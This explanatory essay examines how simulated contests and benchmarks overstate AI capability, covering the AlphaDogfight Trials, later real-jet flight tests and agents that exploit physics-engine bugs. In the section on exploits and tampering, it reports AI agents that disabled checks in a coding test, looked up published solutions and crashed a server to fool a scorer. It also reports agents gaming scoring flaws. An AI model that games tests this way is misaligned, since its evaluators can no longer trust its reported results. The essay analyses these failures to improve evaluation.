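# How simulated contests overstate AI capability

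## What a simulated contest measures and how its score can mislead

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that virtual robots trained to reach a goal in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, learned to take shortcuts by driving into walls and sliding along them. The physical robot stops as soon as its bumper touches a wall, so the shortcut works only in the simulator.

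A simulator is software that models a real situation, such as a robot in a room, a dogfight, a company's computer network or a shop's help desk. The AI system that acts inside it is called the agent. At each step the agent receives information and chooses an action. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, which is usually a trained neural network. Developers often train a policy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. After each action the simulator returns a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

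A simulated contest tests an AI system in a simulator and scores it either against opponents, as in the AlphaDogfight air-combat tournament of 2020, or against a target score. The result depends on both the system's policy and the simulator. How well it predicts performance with real robots, pilots or customers depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the features of them that the policy relies on.

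### Five places for a gap

The Markov decision process, reinforcement learning's standard mathematical description of such settings, is a convenient way to divide a simulator into parts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use four of its elements: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds, and how the reward scores the result. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) had already used the same elements to group robotics remedies for the gap between simulation and reality. Liu and colleagues apply the scheme to agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools.

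A contest has a fifth element, the opponent or whoever else takes part. Mathematically, the other party is part of how the world responds, but it is worth examining separately because people adapt and are harder to model than friction. A simulator gap is any point where one of the five elements differs from the situation being simulated.

The first difference between simulation and reality is in what the agent can observe. Habitat gave its agents their exact position and heading, which no indoor sensor does. On the real robot, position estimates from wheel counters and motion sensors were off by 40 centimetres on average, twice the 20-centimetre margin allowed for a successful stop. Kadian and colleagues had to mount a laser scanner to reduce the error to about 7 centimetres.

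Habitat's actions also had no random error. A command to go forward 0.25 metres moved the virtual robot exactly 0.25 metres, unless it hit something. Real motors are less exact, so the same list of commands can leave a real robot in very different places.

When an agent books flights or queries databases, the world responds through software tools. In most tests, these tools return a clean answer every time, while real services time out, refuse access or return garbled data. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the answer to a model's first tool call with an error of this kind. One small model, trained only on clean examples, failed 808 of these trials. In 47% of the failures, it made no second call and instead wrote a message, often advising the user to try again later.

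A contest's scoring can be wrong even when the rest of the contest is sound. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, passes a conversation if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of its tasks and then asked them how it had gone. Among the conversations that failed the automatic check, participants considered 70.6% successful. They considered 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

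In τ-bench, a second language model normally plays the customer. Simulated customers tend to be polite and patient, and they volunteer names and order numbers at once. The same agent succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. Those people were playing customers from written instructions, so even the lower figure is only an estimate of how the agent would perform with real customers.

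These gaps differ in how much they lower accuracy. In the *AgentRobustBench* tests of 21 models, Zhou and colleagues found that typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusing duplicate tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failed tool calls by about 30, and misleading tool names and cost notes by about 40. Each fault occurred in every trial, so these figures measure how much a fault lowers accuracy when it happens, not how often it happens. The paper classes the misleading names and notes as reward faults, but they are text that the agent reads and could equally be classed as observation faults. The models were small by current standards, though the larger ones among them did not reliably handle the faults better.

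### Overstatement, exploits and tampering

Overstatement is the simulated score minus the real score, for the same policy on the same task with the same measure. Liu and colleagues define the gap this way, which in symbols is

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where π is the policy and ψ is the measure, taken in simulation (s) and in reality (r). A policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated runs and 55% of real ones has an overstatement of 25 points.

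The formula includes π because two policies in the same simulator can have very different overstatements. Kadian and colleagues ran nine policies under the settings of a public Habitat competition and then on the robot. They scored each policy from 0 to 1, with more credit for shorter routes to the goal. One policy scored 0.69 in simulation and 0.44 in reality, an overstatement of 0.25. Another scored 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 in reality, an overstatement of −0.16.

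Many gaps between a simulator and reality do no harm. When the same team searched for the Habitat settings whose scores best tracked the real robot, the best settings turned wall-sliding off and set motion noise to zero. No real robot moves with perfect precision, but assuming so was harmless here. The team suspects that its noise model was inaccurate, in which case leaving noise out did less harm than including the wrong noise. Counting a simulator's unrealistic features is therefore a poor way to judge it.

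An exploit is a strategy that scores well because of a simulator gap and would fail or be worthless without it. Wall-sliding is common in game engines because it gives human players smooth control, and it is harmless as long as no policy depends on it. It became an exploit when training produced a policy that did depend on it, even though the simulator's code had not changed.

Tampering means winning by changing the contest's files or reading its answers instead of playing. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found cases of both tampering and exploits. Some agents tampered by looking up published solutions to hacking puzzles on the web, and some by disabling the checks in a coding test. In another test, the task was to break into a server through a particular flaw, but some agents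 crashed the server instead, and the automatic scorer accepted this. At least 4.8% of that test's logs contained a success obtained by cheating. The crash is better described as an exploit, because the agents left the scorer alone and an intruder who wanted the server's data would gain nothing from it. Hamin and Edelman instead distinguish finding the solution ("solution contamination") from fooling the scorer ("grader gaming"), so they class both the crashed server and the disabled checks as grader gaming.

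Exploits and tampering call for different conclusions. An agent that uses an exploit has real skill, but the skill works only in the flawed simulator, and correcting the simulator allows a fair retest. When an agent tampers, the contest doesn't measure the skill it was meant to test, though it may show that the agent is resourceful with computers. Tampering is also common in current models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

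### Why optimisation finds the gaps

Training can produce an exploit that nobody designed, because it varies the policy, keeps the changes that raise the score, and gets no correction from reality while it runs inside the simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a learning algorithm will use a flaw in the physics model whenever the flaw raises the score, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Physics limits how well any policy can do where the simulator is accurate, but errors in the agent's favour remove that limit, so a thorough enough search tends to find and use them.

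Overstatement also arises without any exploit, from the mere act of picking a winner. Suppose a developer has 20 policies, and each of them succeeds in exactly 50% of real attempts. Each simulated score is that 50% plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The simulator is fair on average, and the mean of the 20 scores will be close to 50%. But the developer reports the best one. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87 on average, so the winner's expected score is

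50 + 1.87 × 10 ≈ 69%.

The winner's real success rate is still 50%, so the expected overstatement is 19 points. Even the runner-up's expected score is about 64%. The size of the error affects the winner's expected score more than the number of candidates does. With 5 policies that score is about 62%, and with 39 it is about 72%. With 20 policies, halving the standard deviation to 5 points lowers it to about 59%.

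Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. In an example from the paper, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The effect needs neither a bell curve nor equally good policies. Muratore and colleagues give a general version, the "simulation optimization bias", for simulated scores whose errors average out to zero. Write J(θ) for the true expected score of policy θ and Ĵ(θ) for its simulated score. Then

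E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ),

where each maximum runs over all policies and E is the average over the ways the simulator's errors might have fallen. The argument is short. However the errors fall, the highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of the policy that is truly best. Averaged over the errors, the truly best policy's simulated score equals its true score. So the winning score is on average at least as high as the best that any policy can truly achieve, and the policy that won may not be the best one.

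Whether a rerun would expose the problem depends on where the error comes from. Some of it is chance, because a batch of 25 pass-or-fail runs at a true rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 10 points. If chance were the whole error, a fresh batch would bring the winner back towards 50%. But if the error comes from a gap between the simulator and reality that happens to suit the winning policy, the same simulator will give it a score near 69% every time.

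Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how hard this second kind of error can be to remove. They simulated a real planning problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and set it up so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method fits a predictive model to past data, uses it to choose an assignment policy, and then uses a model again to estimate the policy's benefit. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. A common safeguard is to choose the policy with one half of the data and evaluate it with the other, but Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

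### Why evaluators simulate anyway, and when the test is too hard

Testing in the real world is much slower than testing in simulation. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of robot time to test nine policies in one room, with a person watching throughout, and they capped collisions at 40 per run to protect the machine. The simulated counterpart took under a minute. The difference is even larger for training. Each policy had practised for 500 million steps, which would have taken at least 28 years at the robot's pace of about six minutes for a run of at most 200 steps. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes reality as the "slow but accurate" test and simulation as the "fast but partially accurate" one. For most development work, only simulation is practical. For air combat or attacks on computer networks, safety would rule out most real trials even if money did not.

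A simulation that is only partly accurate can also understate an agent's ability. It may leave out cues present in the real situation, a simulated customer may be more confusing than a real one, and an automatic scorer may reject a valid solution, as τ-bench's often did. An evaluator who looks only for overstatement will miss these errors, and when testing whether a system can do something dangerous, missing them is worse than missing an overstatement.

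Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers understated an agent's success on some tasks and overstated it on others. They took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, and had people play the customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on the tasks with 60% simulated success.

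The selection effect in reverse probably explains part of the first result. Five simulated runs decided each task's level, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about one time in six, so some of the "impossible" tasks likely failed by chance. Across the six levels, the simulated success rate averages 50% by construction, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. An evaluator who compared only those two numbers would see an overstatement of 5 points, and would miss an understatement of 31 points on the hardest tasks and an overstatement of 21 points on tasks of medium difficulty.

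## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the flight tests that followed

In August 2020 an AI agent named Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a year-long competition organised by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military. The simulator left out much of real air combat. Since 2022 the Air Force and its contractors have flown AI agents in real fighter jets, under conditions that include some of what the simulator left out. These flights make it possible to see how well the agents' skill holds up as the tests become more realistic.

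### The competition

DARPA held the trials to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was meant to move AI agents from simulation to full-sized aircraft and increase pilots' trust in the agents. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's own account, lists eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron, which built Falco, was a small company with no history as a traditional defence supplier, while Lockheed is one of the world's largest defence contractors.

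The agents flew a model of the F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves. They controlled the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, up to 50 times per simulated second. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe Lockheed's entry in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* and note that many earlier studies had used cruder simulators or had the agent choose from preset manoeuvres. Flight physics was the contest's strong point, and most of its gaps were in other areas.

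At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, says that Heron's early agents sank below the "hard deck" almost half the time in defensive situations. The hard deck was a 1,000-foot floor, and an agent that flew below it lost the fight.

The agents improved mainly by fighting other agents. The laboratory trained its own best opponent through self-play, in which a new agent fights stored copies of its predecessors and joins the store once it wins often enough. Heron kept a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's Brett Darcey likens it to the league used to train AlphaStar, an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II. Falco trained for about five weeks on at least 4 billion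 examples. Lockheed trained three policies separately, one to get behind the opponent and two to shoot, and added a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second.

The finals ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. After two days of matches against the laboratory's agents and each other, four teams advanced to a knockout round with 20 fights per match. Heron beat Aurora 17–2, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final.

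Falco then fought a pilot known publicly only by his call sign, Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, which trains the Air Force's expert instructors. Banger lost all five fights in about ten minutes, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that he never fired a shot. Lockheed's agent, which had clearly lost the final, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result did not depend on something peculiar to Falco.

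### The damage rule and the head-on pass

There were no bullets in the contest. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, 2 degrees wide (1 degree either side), at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope and colleagues give the rate as

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500,

and zero at any other distance. Each aircraft began with a health of 1 and lost when it reached 0. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

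Neither side had a trigger to pull, which Bell said spared Heron from having to teach the agent when to fire, a skill for which training data is "really sparse". Ammunition could not run out either. The agents could observe their fuel, but there was no count of rounds.

The rule made a head-on pass extremely valuable. Suppose two F-16s fly straight at each other at about 450 knots each, a closing speed of 1,520 feet per second. They cover the 2,500 feet of firing range in

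2500 / 1520 ≈ 1.64 seconds.

Over that time the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 per second, so it averages 0.5, and an agent with perfect aim deals

0.5 × 1.64 ≈ 0.82.

That is 82% of a fresh opponent's health in a single pass. At any closing speed below 1,250 feet per second, one perfect pass would destroy the opponent. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that Falco won some of its fights against other agents in one pass.

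In a head-on pass the opponent can aim too, and two perfect shots would deal equal damage. The aircraft that holds its aim longer has the advantage. Lockheed's agent tended to stop attacking inside 800 feet and set itself up for the next pass. In the example above, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet takes a fifth of a second but adds 0.19 to the damage, so an agent that breaks off at 800 feet deals 0.64 and takes 0.82 from an opponent that keeps firing to 500 feet.

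Pope and colleagues report that in the final, their agent landed 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It was usually shot down in the first exchange, leaving Falco with little health. When it survived, it generally gained the better position. The team suspects the cause was its decision to multiply both aircraft's health by ten during training. This gave the shooting policies more practice per fight, but probably also trained them to act as if there would always be another pass.

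The simulator's training reward also encouraged such exchanges. It depended on the damage an agent dealt and fell to zero if the agent was destroyed, but damage short of destruction did not reduce it. An agent that survived with 1% of its health could receive as large a reward as one that was undamaged, though an air force would consider those outcomes very different.

Some results were sensitive to much smaller changes. When Lockheed moved its agent to a different type of graphics processor, the network's outputs changed by around one part in a million, a far smaller disturbance than those a real aircraft meets every second. The agent took 50 actions a second, so the differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

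### What the simulator left out

The largest gap between the simulation and real combat was in what the agents knew, and it favored the AI. Each agent received the opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and health with no sensor noise, which is perfect state information. The 1-degree tolerance either side of the nose corresponds to about 52 feet at the far end of the firing range and less than 9 feet at the near end. To aim that precisely, a real aircraft would need to track its opponent continuously to within a few feet during a violent turn. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commentated on the event, called the aiming "superhuman" but told viewers that no one has perfect state information in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020).

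The laboratory tried to give Banger the same information as Falco by showing it on a display in his headset, but he had to read it and react, while Falco received it as numbers. Falco issued commands about ten times a second, more slowly than Lockheed's agent, though Banger thought that it adjusted "on a nanosecond level". Bell credits smooth control for its aim. Falco was still much quicker than a person, who has to look, think and move a stick. AI agents have had the same advantage in video games.

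The simulator also lacked two rules that pilots follow in training. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 0 is directly behind the target and 180 is head-on. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA manager in charge, said the aircraft broke both limits "routinely". Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision before turning away.

A rough calculation shows how much the distance rule matters. In a turn at 9 g, the F-16's limit, an aircraft needs about 1.9 seconds to move 500 feet sideways. At the closing speed in the example, the two aircraft get 2,800 feet closer in that time. A pilot who had to create all 500 feet of separation without the opponent's help would need to turn away almost as soon as the opponent came into range, and would do almost no damage.

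However, these rules apply only in peacetime, so their absence made the contest more like combat in this respect and less like Banger's training. Banger said that he might not be comfortable taking a head-on shot or risking a collision, and that the AI would exploit that. In The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), the former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine noted that Banger did not try for a head-on shot even when he had the chance. Banger instead flew the standard plan of manoeuvring for a shot from behind. The 5–0 score therefore partly reflects a habit that a pilot could unlearn.

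The danger behind the distance rule does carry over to war. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. At the example's closing speed, an attacker that makes its kill at 500 feet reaches the debris a third of a second later. The simulator had no debris, and Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose: taking too much damage from the opponent's cone, or dropping below the hard deck. The lack of debris gave the AI an advantage it would not have in combat.

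Falco's head-on charge is therefore at least partly an exploit, but how much so depends on what the aircraft is worth. Trading one jet for another is a terrible tactic with a pilot aboard, but it might be a good one with a cheap uncrewed aircraft. Banger said that in combat against a single enemy he would "love" to have an autonomous system take that shot. The Aviationist cautions that an enemy who recovered a downed drone might extract and study its AI, so operators would have some reason to avoid losing even cheap drones.

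Other conditions favoured the human. Banger flew from a chair, so he felt none of the g-forces that would have strained his body in a real fight but not affected software. The AI also could not learn during the event, while Banger had watched the earlier matches and could change tactics between rounds. In the fifth round he took the fight down towards the hard deck, where Heron's early agents had been weak. He lasted longer, but Falco stayed above the hard deck and won.

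It is harder to say whom the virtual cockpit favoured. Lemoine argued that fighter pilots don't practise dogfighting in simulators because simulators lack the noise, the forces on the body and the full field of view, and that a keen gamer might do better there than a real pilot. A gamer later scored a kill against Falco, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco*. But to make up for some of what was missing, Banger's headset showed an icon pointing towards the opponent whenever it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was taking damage.

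The contest was also narrow. Every fight with Banger was one against one, with guns only, and started from a neutral position. Neither side had to work out who the enemy was.

The two men closest to the match made modest claims about it. Before the last round Banger admitted, "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working." Afterwards he said that he trusted the AI's fine control and its ability to score kills, and that denying this would show a lack of integrity. Javorsek said the broken safety limits were "exactly what we want", because the agents could explore tactics the Air Force considers too risky to try in training. He would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making intelligent decisions. Other officials claimed more. David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, had opened the finals by saying that the tools were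 "now ready for weapons systems designers".

### From the simulator to a real jet

The first flights came 28 months later, in December 2022, on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists the developers whose agents flew: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Three of the four had been part of the 2020 trials. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with small drones but skipped it.

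In these flights the agents flew a real aircraft, so they had to cope with real air, control surfaces and delays. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, so no sensor had to find an enemy. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large they were.

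In September 2023 an AI agent flying the X-62A faced a real opponent, a crewed F-16, instead of a simulated one. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

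The 2020 safety gap also closed, because developers had encoded safety rules for the agent. According to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. The two aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. Head-on passes had won the 2020 tournament. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, a perfect head-on pass that broke off at 2,000 feet would deal 0.11 damage under the 2020 rule, about five sixths less than the 0.71 for one that continued to 500 feet.

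The Air Force and DARPA have not published who won the dogfights in the flight tests. Officials cited national security and said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking for a winner misses much of the tests' purpose, which is fair, since they were mainly meant to show that a learned policy could fly a fighter safely. But without a published result, the 5–0 score from the simulated trials can't be compared with one from real flight.

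The AI also had human help with sensing. Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that in the earlier dogfights with crewed jets, human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew the aircraft. In May 2024 the Air Force was confident enough to put its civilian head, Frank Kendall, aboard. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the AI flew him at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

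Lockheed Martin also moved from simulation to flight. Its *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI For Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes an agent flying an L-29 training jet against a virtual enemy. The agent gave heading, speed and altitude commands, which are coarser than the stick and throttle movements used in the 2020 trials.

Lockheed's agents flew the X-62A in autumn 2025 in a project named Have Remy, which the company announced in February 2026. Their task was to evade missiles. Engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range. They moved the best agents to more accurate simulators, and at least five of those agents then flew on about six live flights. The missiles in those flights were simulated.

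Most of the manoeuvres were the ones the crews expected, but Aerospace America describes one agent that turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, instead of banking left and pulling up. This left the crew floating out of their seats. A simulated pilot has no body, so training does not discourage manoeuvres that are hard on people unless the designers add a penalty for them. Such manoeuvres might not matter in an uncrewed aircraft.

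In an announcement quoted by The Aviationist, Lockheed claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. Lockheed was describing its own product, and it published no comparison between simulated and real performance. The Air Force participants agreed that the skills had carried over, but they did not judge the agents by how many missiles they avoided, because escape was impossible in some scenarios.

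The flights most relevant to perfect state information took place in April 2026. According to the Air Force's account in Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, agents used live data from an infrared sensor pod to direct the X-62A to intercept a target in the air. The wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this time the AI locked onto the target by itself. Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the agent, reports 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

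The agent no longer had perfect knowledge of its opponent, which had been its greatest advantage in 2020. But the task was easier than a dogfight. An intercept ends when the aircraft reaches a suitable position, and aiming a gun to within 1 degree demands much more of a sensor. Neither announcement says whether the T-38 tried to get away or how many attempts were made, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 27 intercepts. A Lockheed executive said the AI had worked "effectively and reliably" aboard "an operational combat aircraft", but the X-62A is a test aircraft, and the claim of reliability can't be checked without the number of attempts.

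By July 2026 AI was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, one of a group fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced this and quoted its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". He was referring to fights beyond visual range, where there is more uncertainty about the enemy than in any of the 2020 matches.

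### How wrong were the enthusiasts and the critics?

No one can measure how much the trials overstated Falco's ability without its score on the same task in a real jet, and no one has reported flying Falco in a jet against a pilot. The agents that did fly came later, and engineers had adapted them to the aircraft over many months. Their success shows that the approach can work in a real aircraft, but not that the 2020 winner would have worked without similar changes.

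The simulated win overstated some skills much more than others. It was a fairly good guide to whether a learned policy could handle a fighter in hard manoeuvres, as agents were doing so in a real F-16 within two and a half years. It probably overstated gunnery by a large margin. Falco's wins depended on exact knowledge of the target and on passes so close that debris could have destroyed the winner, and no published flight has combined live sensors with close-range shooting. The contest did not involve missiles, groups of aircraft or identifying an enemy, so it provides almost no evidence about them. Honey's statement that the tools were ready for weapons designers went well beyond this evidence.

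The critics were right about nearly every gap they named but wrong to expect the gaps to last. In 2020, The Aviationist concluded that the AI's abilities were "probably nowhere near" a human pilot's yet, and reported Javorsek's estimate that even finished systems would need ten years before they could fly a real F-16. It took 28 months to get a system into the air, though in a special test aircraft with a safety pilot. Live sensing, which the critics rightly stressed, took more than five and a half years and has so far been used only in intercepts.

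Whether an AI agent can beat a good pilot in a real dogfight is still publicly disputed. Restoring the missing constraints to the simulator one at a time would show how much each contributed to the 5–0 score. The win–loss record from September 2023 is more direct evidence, but the Air Force and DARPA are keeping it secret.

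## Agents that exploit errors in simulated physics

The AlphaDogfight simulator computed flight fairly accurately, and most of its gaps were in other areas. In other simulated tasks the physics was wrong, and training produced behaviour that depended on the error. The best-known cases date from 1994 to 2019 and involve simple bodies and small neural networks, but simulators still rely on the same kinds of approximation.

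### How a physics engine can create energy

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes how objects move. It stores the position and velocity of every object and advances time in small steps, often between a thousandth and a hundredth of a second. At each step it adds up the forces on an object, works out the acceleration and updates the object's motion. The simplest way to do this is Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step:

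new position = position + h × velocity

new velocity = velocity + h × acceleration,

where h is the length of the step.

Real velocities change during the step, so the method makes a small error each time. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, the two updates multiply the energy at every step by

1 + (2πfh)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second. A real spring of this kind would keep its energy constant. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second. One that bounces ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 51 in the same time. A simulated body that twitches fast enough therefore has a source of free energy. Many engines now use variants with much smaller errors.

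A physics engine can also miss collisions if it checks for them only at each time step. An object moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so it can pass through a thin wall by being in front of it at one step and behind it at the next.

More often the object ends up partly inside the wall or floor, and the engine pushes it out again. Many engines compute this push as if the surface were a stiff spring. A real surface absorbs at least as much energy while it compresses as it later gives back. A simulated object can jump to a depth d in one step, without slowing down on the way, and the push then adds up to

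½kd²

of energy, where k is the stiffness of the spring. Take a 1-kilogram block that lands at 2 metres per second and sinks 2 centimetres in a single step. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the correction can add 4 joules. That is twice the energy the block had when it landed, and enough to lift it 40 centimetres.

Overlap can also give an agent more grip than is physically possible. Engines usually cap friction at a fixed multiple of the force that presses two surfaces together. If an overlap makes the engine overestimate that force, the cap rises too, and a foot can grip a surface it should slide off.

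### Evolved creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network controlling each creature's joints. The program scored each creature, copied the best with random changes, and repeated the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories that Sims co-authored, describes what went wrong.

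When Sims tried to evolve swimming, the engine used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary motion. But some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he tried to evolve jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their body parts together. This triggered a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air.

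Some of Sims's creatures exploited a flaw in the scoring rather than an error in the physics. He scored walking by average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also gain speed by falling. Sims corrected the scoring by letting each creature settle before measurement began.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution then produced creatures with only a few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective push made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

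The collection also describes evolving robots in the video game *NERO* that learned to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. In another case, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for lower forces on the aircraft and pilot. The best-scoring controllers applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

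Some odd-looking solutions are not exploits. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved a controller for a simulated robot arm without realising that a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia swung the whole robot round. The bug made the task harder, and the solution relied on momentum, which real arms also have.

These stories are first-hand anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues called for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution exploited nothing, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are. The same is true of its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which has 26 anecdotes and covers newer methods, including reinforcement learning.

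### Agents that rode on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for using the boxes and ramps in the environment.

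After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had begun dragging the ramps away and locking them. The team expected ramp locking to be the last strategy, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding the box to the shelter.

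Someone standing on a real box can't move it along steadily by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the box as hard as their hands pull. In the simulator, the movement action applied a force to the agent even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it moved the box too. Smaller time steps would not have helped, because the error was in the movement rule, not in the arithmetic.

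The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building a shelter. This only partly worked, and their average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Baker and colleagues documented box surfing better than most exploits. They tracked how far the boxes moved over three training runs and found a slight increase when surfing appeared. For other exploits, they reported only that they had seen them. In the first version of the game, which had no boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. In a later version, according to an OpenAI blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the contact physics force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

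### Simulated runners

The "Learning to Run" competition, held in 2017 for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used a much more detailed body. Its organisers, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, gave 442 teams a simulated human with 18 leg muscles (*Learning to Run challenge*, 2018). The score was the distance covered in 10 seconds over a course with obstacles, minus a penalty for straining the ligaments. The best score was 45.97, or about 46 metres, which is a brisk but possible pace for a human runner.

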